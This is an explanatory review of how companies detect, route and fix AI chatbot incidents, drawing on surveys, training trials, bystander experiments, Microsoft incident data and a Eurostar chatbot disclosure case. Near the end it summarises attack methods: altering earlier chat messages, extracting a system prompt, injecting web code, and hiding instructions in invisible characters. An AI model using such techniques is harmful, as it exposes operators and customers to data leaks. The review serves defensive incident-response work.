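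Nearly all the managers worried that engineers would accidentally paste customer data or company secrets into a chatbot. Their rules depended on the product. Companies using free commercial chatbots focused on what staff must not share, because the provider might train its models on what they enter. Those with paid licences specified which chatbots to use and how to set them up. Companies running their own models emphasised checking the output more, and some in aviation and car making banned using chatbots to write code.

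Only three of the managers reported a formal policy document. Most companies announced their rules in conversation, by email or in a company-wide message, often as briefly as "do not share confidential information". Managers at smaller companies said this worked well and had caused no misunderstandings. They may be right, since everyone in a company of eight knows whom to ask. But managers don't always hear about misunderstandings right away, particularly when an employee has just pasted a customer list into a chatbot by mistake.

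A rule against sharing data also leaves that employee without instructions for what to do next. A company could tell staff, in one more sentence, to call the security lead straight away and not to delete the conversation. Whether they would do so depends partly on how the company treats mistakes. The education company's chief executive said it saw mistakes "more as a learning opportunity for everyone" and looked for faults in its own training or policies. An employee who believes that will probably report sooner than one who expects a reprimand, though the interviews didn't test this.

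Some companies used technical controls to enforce their rules. One aviation company built a chatbot with separate environments for different security clearances, so managers with more access could upload documents but developers couldn't. An IT services company blocked outside chatbots with its firewall and repeated its training every six months, tailored to each role. Khojah and colleagues note that strict blocking can push staff towards workarounds, whereas looser approaches depend on their cooperation.

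Companies that kept chatbots out of software development wanted access to employees' prompts. They stored the conversations in case they needed them, but didn't actively check the prompts against the policy. These records would help a responder reconstruct a leak, but only after someone else had noticed it.

Eleven managers can't represent companies in general, and each described only one organisation, from a manager's point of view. Most of the chatbots were also for the companies' own staff, where the person who causes a leak can report it directly. With a shop's chatbot, a customer, a support desk and often a supplier stand between the fault and the person who can fix it.

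### From unclear ownership to a slower response

The Cloud Security Alliance claims that mature governance is the "strongest predictor" of readiness for AI, which is the closest these surveys come to evidence that better organisation improves security. Among organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 46% reported early adoption of AI agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies. Organisations with comprehensive policies were also more likely to have tested AI for security work, and 65% were already training staff on AI tools.

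These figures measure adoption and preparation. A company can introduce agents early and train everyone, yet still respond slowly to a complaint. Differences in resources could also explain the pattern, because a company with more money and specialists can more easily write a detailed policy and try agents early. Only about a quarter of the organisations had comprehensive governance, so the figures for that group rest on roughly 75 responses.

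Some companies may also have assigned clear roles because an earlier incident went badly. In the UK government's survey, 61% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack acted to prevent another, and 31% changed their staffing or training. A survey that compared ownership with past incidents could therefore find that the best-organised companies had the most incidents, even if the new roles were working.

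Interviews give better evidence of how a delay might happen, but they depend on memory and on one person's view. Mink and colleagues' participants explained why nobody had built a defence, not why a response took 20 hours. To show that unclear ownership caused a delay, a researcher would need to know when a report arrived, changed hands and led to action, and to compare those times with those from similar incidents where the owner was clear.

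Because the surveys focus on who is in charge, they also miss much of the delay in handling an incident. At the furniture retailer, most of the delay in stopping the leak came before anyone argued over who could switch off order lookup. None of the surveys' ownership questions cover who receives a customer's complaint or where it goes next.

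## Experiments on training and shared responsibility

Companies that train staff and name an owner for each chatbot assume that training changes what people do and that a problem gets attention sooner when one person is responsible for it. Surveys are poorly suited to testing either assumption, because companies with clear ownership also differ from other companies in many ways. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to training or no training, or to sole or shared responsibility.

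No published experiment appears to have measured whether AI security training or rehearsing an AI incident makes a company respond faster. The most useful evidence comes from experiments with simulated phishing emails and a 1960s experiment with a staged seizure.

### Trials of AI security training and exercises

The study closest to a trial of AI security training is *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025), which randomly assigned 151 US adults to one of two three-minute lessons. It took each participant about 15 minutes in total. One lesson taught people to think a problem through before consulting an AI system and to check important AI output against an independent source. The other covered software updates, backups and passwords. On an 18-question test afterwards, the first group averaged 65.3% and the second 57.4%.

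The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test was built around principles that only the first group had just learned. On questions about awareness of AI threats, which come closest to what a support agent needs, the scores were 62.0% and 57.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants did not have to report anything, and Aydin did not test what they remembered later.

Other studies are smaller. *TrainShield* (2026) describes a browser extension that shows a short lesson when the user does something risky. Eighteen testers used it for about two weeks and rated it well, but the study had no comparison group and the testers judged their own awareness. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) gave 15 people security tasks and a chatbot secretly manipulated to give some bad advice. Participants' trust in the chatbot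 was related to their familiarity with the task and confidence in their own judgement. The study did not test training, but its results hint that a support agent who knows the order system well might be quicker to doubt the chatbot.

Research on tabletop exercises has the same gap. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, screened 140 papers and found 14 that met their criteria. Only three covered the assessment of participants or facilitators. Six discussed how well the exercise had worked, but none of the six reported using a specific research method. One paper proposed that observers score each team's timeliness and accuracy, which is close to what a company would want to know.

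In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) have since studied 76 learners in 23 teams, who played incident responders in exercises of roughly 90 minutes. The researchers compared the kind of thinking each task required with the kind shown in the team's emails. For instance, a team might have needed to judge whether to notify an authority but only asked someone for a log file. Each step of mismatch on a three-point scale cut the odds of completing the task by about 35%, although the mismatch explained very little of the overall variation. Every team took part in an exercise, so the results can't show whether exercises improve the response to a later incident. Gekker and colleagues still list AI incident exercises and playbooks validated in operation among the work to be done.

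### The UC San Diego Health trial

The evidence on phishing training is much better. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023, normally one each per month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in an email saw a training page, which was either fixed text or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice about that particular email. Anyone who clicked in the fifth group, the control, saw only an error message.

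Averaged across the ten emails, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as the email and the month, training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%.

The choice of email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a new vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email before a course and the password email afterwards would see clicks fall by more than 90%, even if nobody had learned anything. Without a control group, a company's before-and-after figures are therefore weak evidence that its training works.

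Ho and colleagues also studied the annual security course that all employees had to take. People who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue. The hospital did not randomise the timing of the course, so this is weaker evidence than the main trial.

The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who never clicked also never saw a training page, but they still counted as part of a trained group. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running such a programme more than what a person gains by working through a lesson.

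Among people who received interactive lessons, those who finished at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who finished none. This may be because more careful employees are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a fixed-text page did no better than those who didn't. Their argument is reasonable, but finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, which may have selected for careful people more strongly than scrolling to a button on the fixed-text page did.

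### Larger effects and other formats

Some earlier trials were even less encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training pages could make people more likely to fall for phishing. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped a little. But according to Ho and colleagues, people who received only an email warning them of consequences if they failed again did just as well. The reminder may therefore have helped more than the training content.

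Most of the larger effects come from laboratory studies. In one, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas many hospital employees closed the page immediately. Several workplace studies also recorded falling click rates, but they had no control group, so the later emails may have been easier to spot. The gains may not last. Ho and colleagues cite research in which quiz scores returned to their earlier level after four to five months, and another study in which the benefit of a single session disappeared after one month.

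Fewer trials have tested training for a specific role. In *T1GER*, Glas, Kersten and colleagues (2026) worked with a commercial security operations centre that trains new analysts to judge alerts. They randomly assigned 144 students to the centre's existing exercise or to a redesigned version with hints, feedback and a leaderboard. Both groups investigated the same recorded attack. The redesign group found the exercise more motivating, and those who finished in time took an average of 65 minutes, compared with 73 in the other group.

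Knowledge scores were statistically similar in both groups, and the redesign group scored slightly lower on questions about applying the method to other alerts (44% against 54%), so the trial doesn't show that this group would handle a real alert faster. Since both groups received role-specific training, the trial also can't show whether such training works better than general training or none.

### What carries over to a support desk

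Success in a phishing trial mostly means not clicking. A support agent has the harder task of recognising that a vague complaint may be a leak, choosing the right label and passing it on. Someone who never clicks on a suspicious link could still file a stranger's address under "wrong answer", as the furniture retailer's agent did.

Lain and colleagues counted reports as well as clicks. Employees reported suspicious emails quickly enough for the company to detect new phishing campaigns early, and they kept doing so over many months without creating too much work for the security team. This is encouraging, but the lamp complaint reached only one agent, while a phishing campaign may reach hundreds of people, of whom only a few need to report it.

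The hospital's low completion rate may be less relevant to a retailer with ten support agents, which can set aside half an hour and watch them sort sample complaints. The variation between emails applies more directly to chatbot complaints. Almost any agent would recognise "your chatbot gave me another customer's address" as a leak, but fewer would recognise "your chatbot keeps going on about a sofa" as a possible security incident. A company should test agents on both kinds of complaint, and compare trained agents with untrained ones on the same complaints.

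*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's AI tool for sorting emails that employees had reported as phishing. Analysts with the tool correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the tool, and the trial tested software instead of training. Still, part of the gain came from putting the reports in a better order. The lamp complaint spent a night in a queue, and better sorting might have shortened that wait more than a better-trained agent would have.

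### The seizure experiment

The case for naming one owner often rests on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act. Darley and Latané (1968) tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* with students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and joined an intercom discussion in which the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help.

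Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long she took to leave the room and report the emergency. Only one microphone worked at a time, so she couldn't find out whether anyone else had gone for help. The last column of the table is calculated from their reporting rates using their own formula.

| Bystanders, including the student | Number of students | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander would report before it ended |
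|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The chance that at least one bystander reports is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is each person's chance of reporting and *n* is the number of bystanders. With five bystanders, each has a 69% chance of not reporting in time, so the chance that all five fail is 0.69<sup>5</sup>, or about 16%. By the end of the seizure, the victim was therefore about as likely to get help from a group of five as from one person. But after 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had reported, while nobody in the five-bystander condition had.

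Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided, torn between guilt about doing nothing and fear of looking foolish. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had made no difference to them. If staff don't notice the effect in themselves either, asking them whether shared ownership slows them down may not reveal much.

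### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined decades of research and confirmed that people are generally less likely to help when others are present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of people sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and threatening, the figures were 44% and 40%.

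Footage of real fights is even more encouraging. For *Would I be helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues analysed security camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and the victim was more likely to get help when more people were present. Each person could still be more hesitant in a crowd, since a larger crowd has more potential helpers to make up for it.

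These results suggest that people hesitate less when danger is obvious. Most chatbot incidents are much less obvious at first. A screenshot of a sofa order doesn't look like an emergency, so staff who share responsibility for it may hesitate like the participants who watched the small man.

Workplace studies have found a similar effect when employees decide whether to raise a problem. Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes research by Insiya Hussain, Subra Tangirala and colleagues, who surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. In all three studies, people were less willing to tell management about a problem when they thought colleagues also knew about it. This held even after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and expected it to do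 any good. The problems were not security incidents, and the studies measured willingness to speak up, not how long problems took to fix.

The most direct support for naming a person comes from online chat rooms. In *Bystander intervention in computer-mediated communication* (2000), Patrick Markey studied requests for help in 400 chat groups. Help took longer to arrive when more people were present. When the request named one person, help arrived faster and the effect of group size almost disappeared. The question, how to look at another user's profile, was trivial, and anyone could answer it. A request to switch off a chatbot that brings in sales is different, because the named person may know what to do and still not want to do it.

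### From strangers to teams

Unlike a company's staff, the students had no assigned duties, couldn't talk to one another and had only minutes to act. The action was simple and required no permission. Staff can see whether a colleague has picked up a ticket, ask who is dealing with it and rehearse beforehand, all of which should weaken diffusion of responsibility. But they may need approval, or fear blame for jamming the phone lines.

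Diffusion of responsibility explains little of the retailer's delay. The support agent acted on the complaint but sent it to the wrong queue. The security lead and the product manager delayed because they disagreed and neither knew who had the authority to decide, not because each assumed the other would act. A named decision-maker would have helped by settling the disagreement, an effect that none of these experiments tested.

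The experiments are more relevant when a warning goes to a group. Suppose the retailer's monitoring software posts an alert in a channel that 12 engineers read. Each may think a colleague is already investigating, much as the students could. Sending the alert to the engineer on duty would remove that reason not to act, as would a rule that someone must claim it within five minutes.

Naming an owner could also make other staff less likely to report problems. If they know that the head of product is responsible for the chatbot, they may assume she has already heard about a problem. Darley and Latané tested a similar situation on a small scale, in which the other bystander to a seizure claimed to be a premedical student who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five participants still reported the seizure, but that is too few to settle the matter. It is safer to make one person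 responsible for the decision while still requiring everyone to report problems, even if they think someone else already has.

An owner also has to be reachable. At the rates in the seizure experiment, there was an 84% chance that at least one of five hesitant people would report in time. An owner who answers the phone 95% of the time would do better, but could not be reached during a flight. A company that replaces a shared inbox with one owner therefore needs a deputy, and a rule for how long to wait before calling the deputy.

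## Incident records: detection, reassignment and repair time

Experiments can isolate the effect of training or of other bystanders, but their participants have no real product to repair. Companies that run large online services record who noticed each incident, which teams handled it and when its effects stopped, but they rarely publish these records. Most of the available figures come from researchers at Microsoft or working with it. These figures mainly cover slow or broken services and include few attacks or leaks.

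### Microsoft's generative AI incidents

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services. The generative AI services include Azure OpenAI, which gives other companies access to OpenAI's GPT models.

The researchers used records from June 2020 to February 2024 of incidents that engineers had mitigated or resolved. They classified an incident as generative AI if its record named a generative AI service or its title contained a term such as "OpenAI", "GPT" or "LLM". They compared the resulting hundreds of thousands of incidents with an equal number from other services over the same period.

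To study causes and repairs, the researchers selected a smaller set of severe incidents with detailed explanations of the cause, leaving out false alarms. Two of them developed categories on 40% of these incidents, tested the categories on another 20% and then labelled the rest. Their agreement scores were about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But they went through several rounds and reported the best one, so the scores probably overstate their agreement a little.

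| Measure | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

A monitor is a program that checks a service and raises an alert, for instance when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. "People" includes customers and Microsoft's engineers. Microsoft doesn't disclose how many hours a unit represents, so only the ratio between the two times is meaningful.

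People probably detected more of the generative AI incidents because the monitoring was less developed. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from those for other kinds of service. Answer quality is also hard to monitor automatically. The furniture retailer had the same problem when its software recorded every order lookup as successful.

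For generative AI, people's reports were false alarms less often than monitors' alerts were, so a company that investigates every alert but leaves complaints in a queue may be prioritizing the wrong source.

### How much reassignment can explain

Teams reassigned 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people detected, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors detected. A monitor's alert often includes the name of the failing service, which the system can use to route the alert, while a customer can usually describe only the symptom.

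In summarising their findings, Chen, Yan and colleagues mention reassignment together with longer repair times, which suggests that the first is a main cause of the second. Their own figures give this little support. The overall reassignment rate for each group depends on how many of its incidents people and monitors detected:

- Generative AI: 0.383 × 14.3% + 0.617 × 9.3% = 11.2%
- Other services: 0.137 × 14.3% + 0.863 × 9.3% = 10.0%

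The extra human reports therefore add about one reassignment per 100 incidents. But generative AI incidents took 72% longer to mitigate on average (1.12 ÷ 0.65 = 1.72).

A small difference in reassignment rates could still matter if each reassignment caused a very long delay. Suppose incidents that stay with their first team take the same time in both groups, and a reassigned incident takes *k* times as long. If *r* is the share of incidents reassigned, the average time is proportional to 1 + *r*(*k* − 1). The table shows how much longer generative AI incidents would take under these assumptions.

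| A reassigned incident takes | Generative AI incidents would take longer by |
|---|---|
| Twice as long | 1% |
| Five times as long | 4% |
| Ten times as long | 6% |
| Any length of time, however long | At most 12% |

This calculation applies the generative AI reassignment rates to the other services, because the study doesn't report separate rates for them. If the other services reassigned far fewer incidents, reassignment could explain more of the 72%. But even if reassignment made an incident take ten times as long, the other services' rate would have to be below 2% to explain all of it. In an earlier study of 20 Microsoft services, the lowest rate was about 4%.

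Generative AI incidents still took longer when the researchers looked only at those detected by monitors, or only at those detected by people. The higher share of human reports therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that generative AI incidents took 1.83 times as long, but they don't explain why this differs from 1.72. The higher figure would leave even more of the gap unexplained.

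### What a wrong assignment costs

Reassignment can greatly delay the incidents it affects even if it explains little of the difference between two groups of services. The earlier study, *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* by Chen, He and colleagues (2019), measured the time from the first report until the incident reached the correct team. At the 20 services, which included Office 365 and Skype, this time was on average about ten times as long for incidents first sent to the wrong team.

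The delay associated with reassignment varied widely between services. At the service with the most reassignments (92% of incidents), reassigned incidents took about 1.1 times as long to reach the right team as incidents that were not reassigned, compared with 24 times as long at the service with the fewest (4%). One possible reason is that some services routinely send everything to one team that passes it on quickly, so a reassignment there is hardly a mistake. A company that counts reassignments should therefore also measure how long each one takes.

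Across the services, an average of 41% of incidents at the second-highest severity level changed teams, but only 1.4% of those at the highest level did. Chen, He and colleagues don't explain why the rate was so much lower at the highest level.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in more recent records. Their paper, *Triangle*, analysed 12 months of incidents from more than 3,000 teams and found that the median triage time rose steeply with each transfer. They also built an AI system that reads an incident report, consults software agents representing different teams and chooses which team should receive it. In use, the system cut the time until the right team started work by 91% in the best case. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft.

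None of these studies randomly chose which incidents went to the wrong team. Vague reports are more likely to be misassigned, and they would probably take longer to assign correctly even if every team were excellent at triage. The tenfold difference therefore probably overstates how much time better assignment alone would save.

Microsoft's scale also limits the comparison with a retailer. *DeepTriage* (2020) describes a system in which hundreds or thousands of teams might receive an incident, whereas the furniture retailer has five functions that might. Microsoft's system phones an engineer about a serious incident and calls a second one if the first doesn't answer. The lamp complaint waited overnight because nobody had classed it as serious, so it wouldn't have triggered such a call. A retailer with few teams may lose more time to a wrong severity rating than to repeated transfers.

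### Why generative AI incidents took longer

Chen, Yan and colleagues offer three other explanations. The first is harder diagnosis. If a chatbot produces gibberish, the cause could be a worn-out processor, a wrong setting, a bug or the way a customer is using it. The causes of the severe incidents were spread widely:

- Infrastructure: 27.2%
- Configuration: 24.5%
- Code bugs: 21.5%
- Customers' use of the service: 14.1%
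- Mistakes by operators: 12.7%

The second explanation is immature monitoring. For every 100 incidents that monitors detected, generative AI services had about 26 different monitors, compared with 74 at other services. Engineers can learn more about the cause of an incident from a specialised monitor's alert. Monitors at generative AI services also raised more false alarms, which take engineers away from real incidents.

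Finally, quick, improvised fixes, such as temporarily limiting one customer's requests, resolved 54.7% of incidents at other services but only 22.4% of generative AI incidents. The rest of the generative AI incidents needed other remedies, such as returning to an earlier version (15.2%) or changing the code (7.6%), or ended when the service recovered by itself (19.7%).

This can't explain the whole gap either, because generative AI incidents took longer within every type of fix. They also took longer at every severity level. Harder diagnosis fits this pattern best, since it would slow almost any repair, but inexperience with new services would do the same. The study can't separate the two because it doesn't report how long diagnosis took.

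### Written guides and faster repairs

Microsoft's engineers use troubleshooting guides, which resemble playbooks but usually deal with one technical fault. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that generative AI incidents with a guide ended sooner than those without one. In *FixItFlow*, Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues (2026) report that Microsoft incidents linked to a guide ended about 2.3 times faster. This comparison covered serious incidents that go straight to an engineer on duty.

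This is some of the best available evidence that written steps help, but it is only a correlation. Engineers write guides for problems they have seen before, and familiar problems are easier to fix. Alerts from monitors also often link to the relevant guide, so part of the guides' apparent benefit may come from more informative alerts.

In an internal Microsoft study, missing information, broken links and incorrect instructions accounted for more than half of users' complaints about incident guides. To reduce the work of writing guides, Unnikrishnan and colleagues had a language model draft them from past incidents. Of 26 engineers, 61.5% rated the drafts as clear, but only 23.1% rated them as complete. None of the 13 who answered a question about adopting a draft said yes. A retailer could use a model to draft its instructions for disabling order lookup, but someone should test every step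 before anyone relies on them.

### What outage records can show about security

The records that Chen, Yan and colleagues analysed come from one company, end in early 2024 and mostly concern reliability. Among the severe generative AI incidents, 49.8% involved poor performance, 35.7% involved failed deployments and 14.5% involved bad output. The last group includes the 3.8% of incidents in which a content filter let harmful material through or blocked something harmless.

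A few of the researchers' examples involve attacks. In one, a malicious user bypassed a limit on request size, so engineers blocked the user and enforced the limit. In another, engineers removed invisible characters from users' requests because an attacker could use them to write instructions that the model would read but people couldn't see. The researchers don't report separate detection or repair times for attacks.

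*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports on all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Monitors caught about 74% of them before customers reported a problem, compared with 61.7% in the earlier study. The difference may reflect better monitoring, but the newer study covers only severe incidents on one platform, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

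They also report that the slowest quarter of incidents took at least 32 hours to mitigate in April and at least 49 in May. The two teams' repair times are not directly comparable, because Ranganathan and colleagues count from the start of the fault, whereas Unnikrishnan and colleagues count from its detection.

All 156 incidents produced an error code, usually for a server failure. The furniture retailer's leak would not have produced one, so faster detection of failed requests is weak evidence that a company would notice a leaked address sooner.

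Records from other providers have a similar bias. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) used providers' public status pages to study outages and recovery at services such as ChatGPT and Claude. These pages report outages, so they can miss a data leak from a chatbot that stays online.

### How organisations respond in public reports

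Public databases cover many more companies. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They used a language model to list what anyone had done in response to each incident, based on one news article per entry. The model found a response in 6,902 articles. Nine were lost to a formatting error, and the model gave each of the remaining 6,893 up to five labels from a list of 32.

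The ranges below show how the results varied across the three databases. A single incident can appear in several rows. Some figures are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Reported response | Share of entries with any response |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or governments | 34–45% |
| Investigating the incident | 30–43% |
| Reporting the incident | 29–42% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
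| Compensation, other financial remedies or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Training, extra staff or support for those affected | 11–17% |
| Denying responsibility or avoiding action | 3–4% |

Investigation was the most common label in all three databases. Each label's share is smaller as a percentage of all labels than as a percentage of incidents, because most incidents received three or four labels. Denial, for example, makes up about 1% of labels.

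The researchers used a second language model to compare 375 extracted statements with the original articles, and it rated 87% of them accurate. Two people then labelled 300 entries without seeing the first model's choices. Their labels matched the first model's more often than each other's. Both people worked from the statements the first model had extracted, so this check couldn't reveal responses it had missed. The researchers gave the first model and both people only the names of the 32 labels, without definitions, which makes overlapping labels less reliable.

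These figures describe what journalists reported, including some promises that companies may not have kept. They don't show whether a response worked. A company with no recorded response may have acted after the article appeared.

### What public reports leave out

Retraining a model, improving a monitor or changing who approves a launch usually happens in private, while a lawsuit or a fine attracts reporters. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore expect legal and financial responses to look more common than they are. They expect avoidance to look less common than it is, because a company that stays silent rarely gives journalists anything to write about.

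One example is a 2023 breach that exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data and gave the company 20 days to report the steps it had taken. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it after fixing several of the problems. This account covers the regulator's decision and the company's public response, but not who at OpenAI first noticed the exposure, how many teams handled the warning or who had the authority to act.

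Databases also miss most incidents that never reach the news. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), people submit only a very small fraction of reported incidents to the AI Incident Database, and almost all the articles are in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the database's incidents. A rise in entries could therefore reflect one submitter's increased activity rather than an increase in incidents.

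The databases also differ in what they count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which separately lists 5,312 hazards that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near misses, and either database may group several related events as one story.

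Comparisons between companies are risky for similar reasons. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A leak of hundreds of addresses by a furniture retailer might never appear in them.

Public records are also a poor source of warnings during an incident. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that reports can take days, weeks or months to enter a database, and they mostly contain broad descriptions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that finding the precise cause often requires information that only the developer has.

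Security incidents involving AI agents are especially hard to study. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) found relatively few documented attacks outside research and no reporting standard designed for them. Drawing on 23 experts, they recommend recording what an agent stored in its memory, which tools it used and how much it could do without approval. EU rules for high-risk AI will require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but an attacker who plants instructions gradually might go unnoticed for longer.

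Those details would help explain an attack, but to learn whether clear ownership speeds up the response, companies would also have to record each handover and whether the chatbot had a named owner at the time. One shop would probably have too few incidents to compare, so companies would need to pool their records. They would have to remove customers' details first and protect the shared system, since the experts warned that incident reports can leak data and that attackers may target the system that collects them.

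## Case reports: flaws reported by outside researchers

Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's chatbot often publish the dates of their emails to the company and of any replies. These dates can help show where a warning stalled, but incident databases rarely include them. Many companies have a vulnerability disclosure programme, a published route for outsiders to report security flaws.

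Two cases from 2025 have fairly detailed public timelines. One concerns the customer chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and mainland Europe, and the other Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Neither company has reported an attack that used the flaws, so in both cases the task was to prevent an incident.

### Eurostar's missing report

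Ross Donald works for Pen Test Partners, a British company that tests other companies' security. He was planning a train trip from London when he started looking into Eurostar's chatbot, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Eurostar had not hired him, but its disclosure programme allowed outsiders to test the site within limits. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, quotes Donald's blog post at length and lists four weaknesses:

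- The server checked only the newest message in a conversation, so a user could alter earlier ones.
- The chatbot could reveal its system prompt and the name of its model.
- The chat window ran any web code that the chatbot's answer contained.
- The server did not properly check the identifiers of conversations and messages.

Getting an answer from Eurostar took much longer than finding the flaws. Most of the dates below come from Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, which summarizes a report by the technology news site The Register.

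| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Donald emails the disclosure programme | 0 |
| 18 June | He follows up, again without a reply | 7 |
| 7 July | Ken Munro, his firm's managing partner, contacts Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn | 26 |
| Mid-July | Eurostar tells Munro to use the disclosure programme | About 33 |
| 31 July | The researchers learn that Eurostar has no record of the report | 50 |
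| 22 December | Pen Test Partners publishes its findings | 194 |

After Donald's first email, Eurostar outsourced the programme and launched a new page with a reporting form. It later found the email and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), acknowledged overlooking it.

The report seems to have taken at least 50 days to reach people who recognised the problem and could act on it. The other three intervals are unknown because the published accounts don't record when the flaws first appeared, when someone decided to fix them or when the repairs were finished. Donald wrote that he didn't know whether Eurostar had been investigating for a while or whether it had fully fixed every issue. Willing writes that his firm confirmed the fixes before publishing, while Briefly reports that Eurostar patched only some of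 the flaws.

Eurostar had a disclosure programme and a head of security, and the researchers contacted both, so unclear ownership is a poor explanation for the delay. Almost half of the 50 days came after Munro messaged the head of security, who could have asked for the original email and passed it to an engineer. Instead, Eurostar sent the researchers back to the route that had already failed.

A company that changes its reporting system can avoid the first part of this delay by monitoring the old address and transferring any open reports. It can also occasionally send a test report to its own programme and measure how long a reply takes.

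### The blackmail remark and Eurostar's reply

During the LinkedIn exchange, the head of security allegedly suggested that the researchers' persistence could amount to blackmail. Donald says nobody had made a threat. In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said it encourages responsible disclosure and reviews all reports carefully, but it didn't address the remark in its published statements.

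Some strangers demand money for trivial or invented flaws, so a head of security has reason to be wary of an unexpected message. But these researchers had already used the company's published reporting route, and the head of security could have confirmed this by looking for their email. Staff who receive such messages need to know how to tell a demand for money from a follow-up to an earlier report. Otherwise, an outsider who finds the next flaw may decide not to report it.

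Eurostar also told City AM that the chatbot was an experimental service with no access to other systems and that "no sensitive customer data was at risk". Donald's findings are mostly consistent with this. He wrote that prompt injection had not exposed other users' data, and he didn't try to open anyone else's conversation. But customers sometimes type names or booking numbers into a chat, so a chatbot can hold personal data without being connected to any accounts. Donald did not test whether the weakly checked identifiers would have let strangers read those conversations.

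Eurostar's claim that it "promptly" addressed issues found in early testing is harder to assess, because nobody outside the company knows when it made the repair. The claim might be true of the repair, but it does not fairly describe how Eurostar handled the report.

### Were the flaws vulnerabilities?

A developer who writes as mldangelo and works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, argues that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. He writes that a vulnerability generally involves both crossing a security boundary, such as a login check, and causing demonstrated harm, and that Donald showed neither.

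| Finding | The developer's assessment | What would make it more serious |
|---|---|---|
| Users can alter earlier messages | They can steer a public help chatbot anyway | A chatbot with private data or the power to act |
| The system prompt leaks | Some AI companies publish theirs | A prompt that contains secrets |
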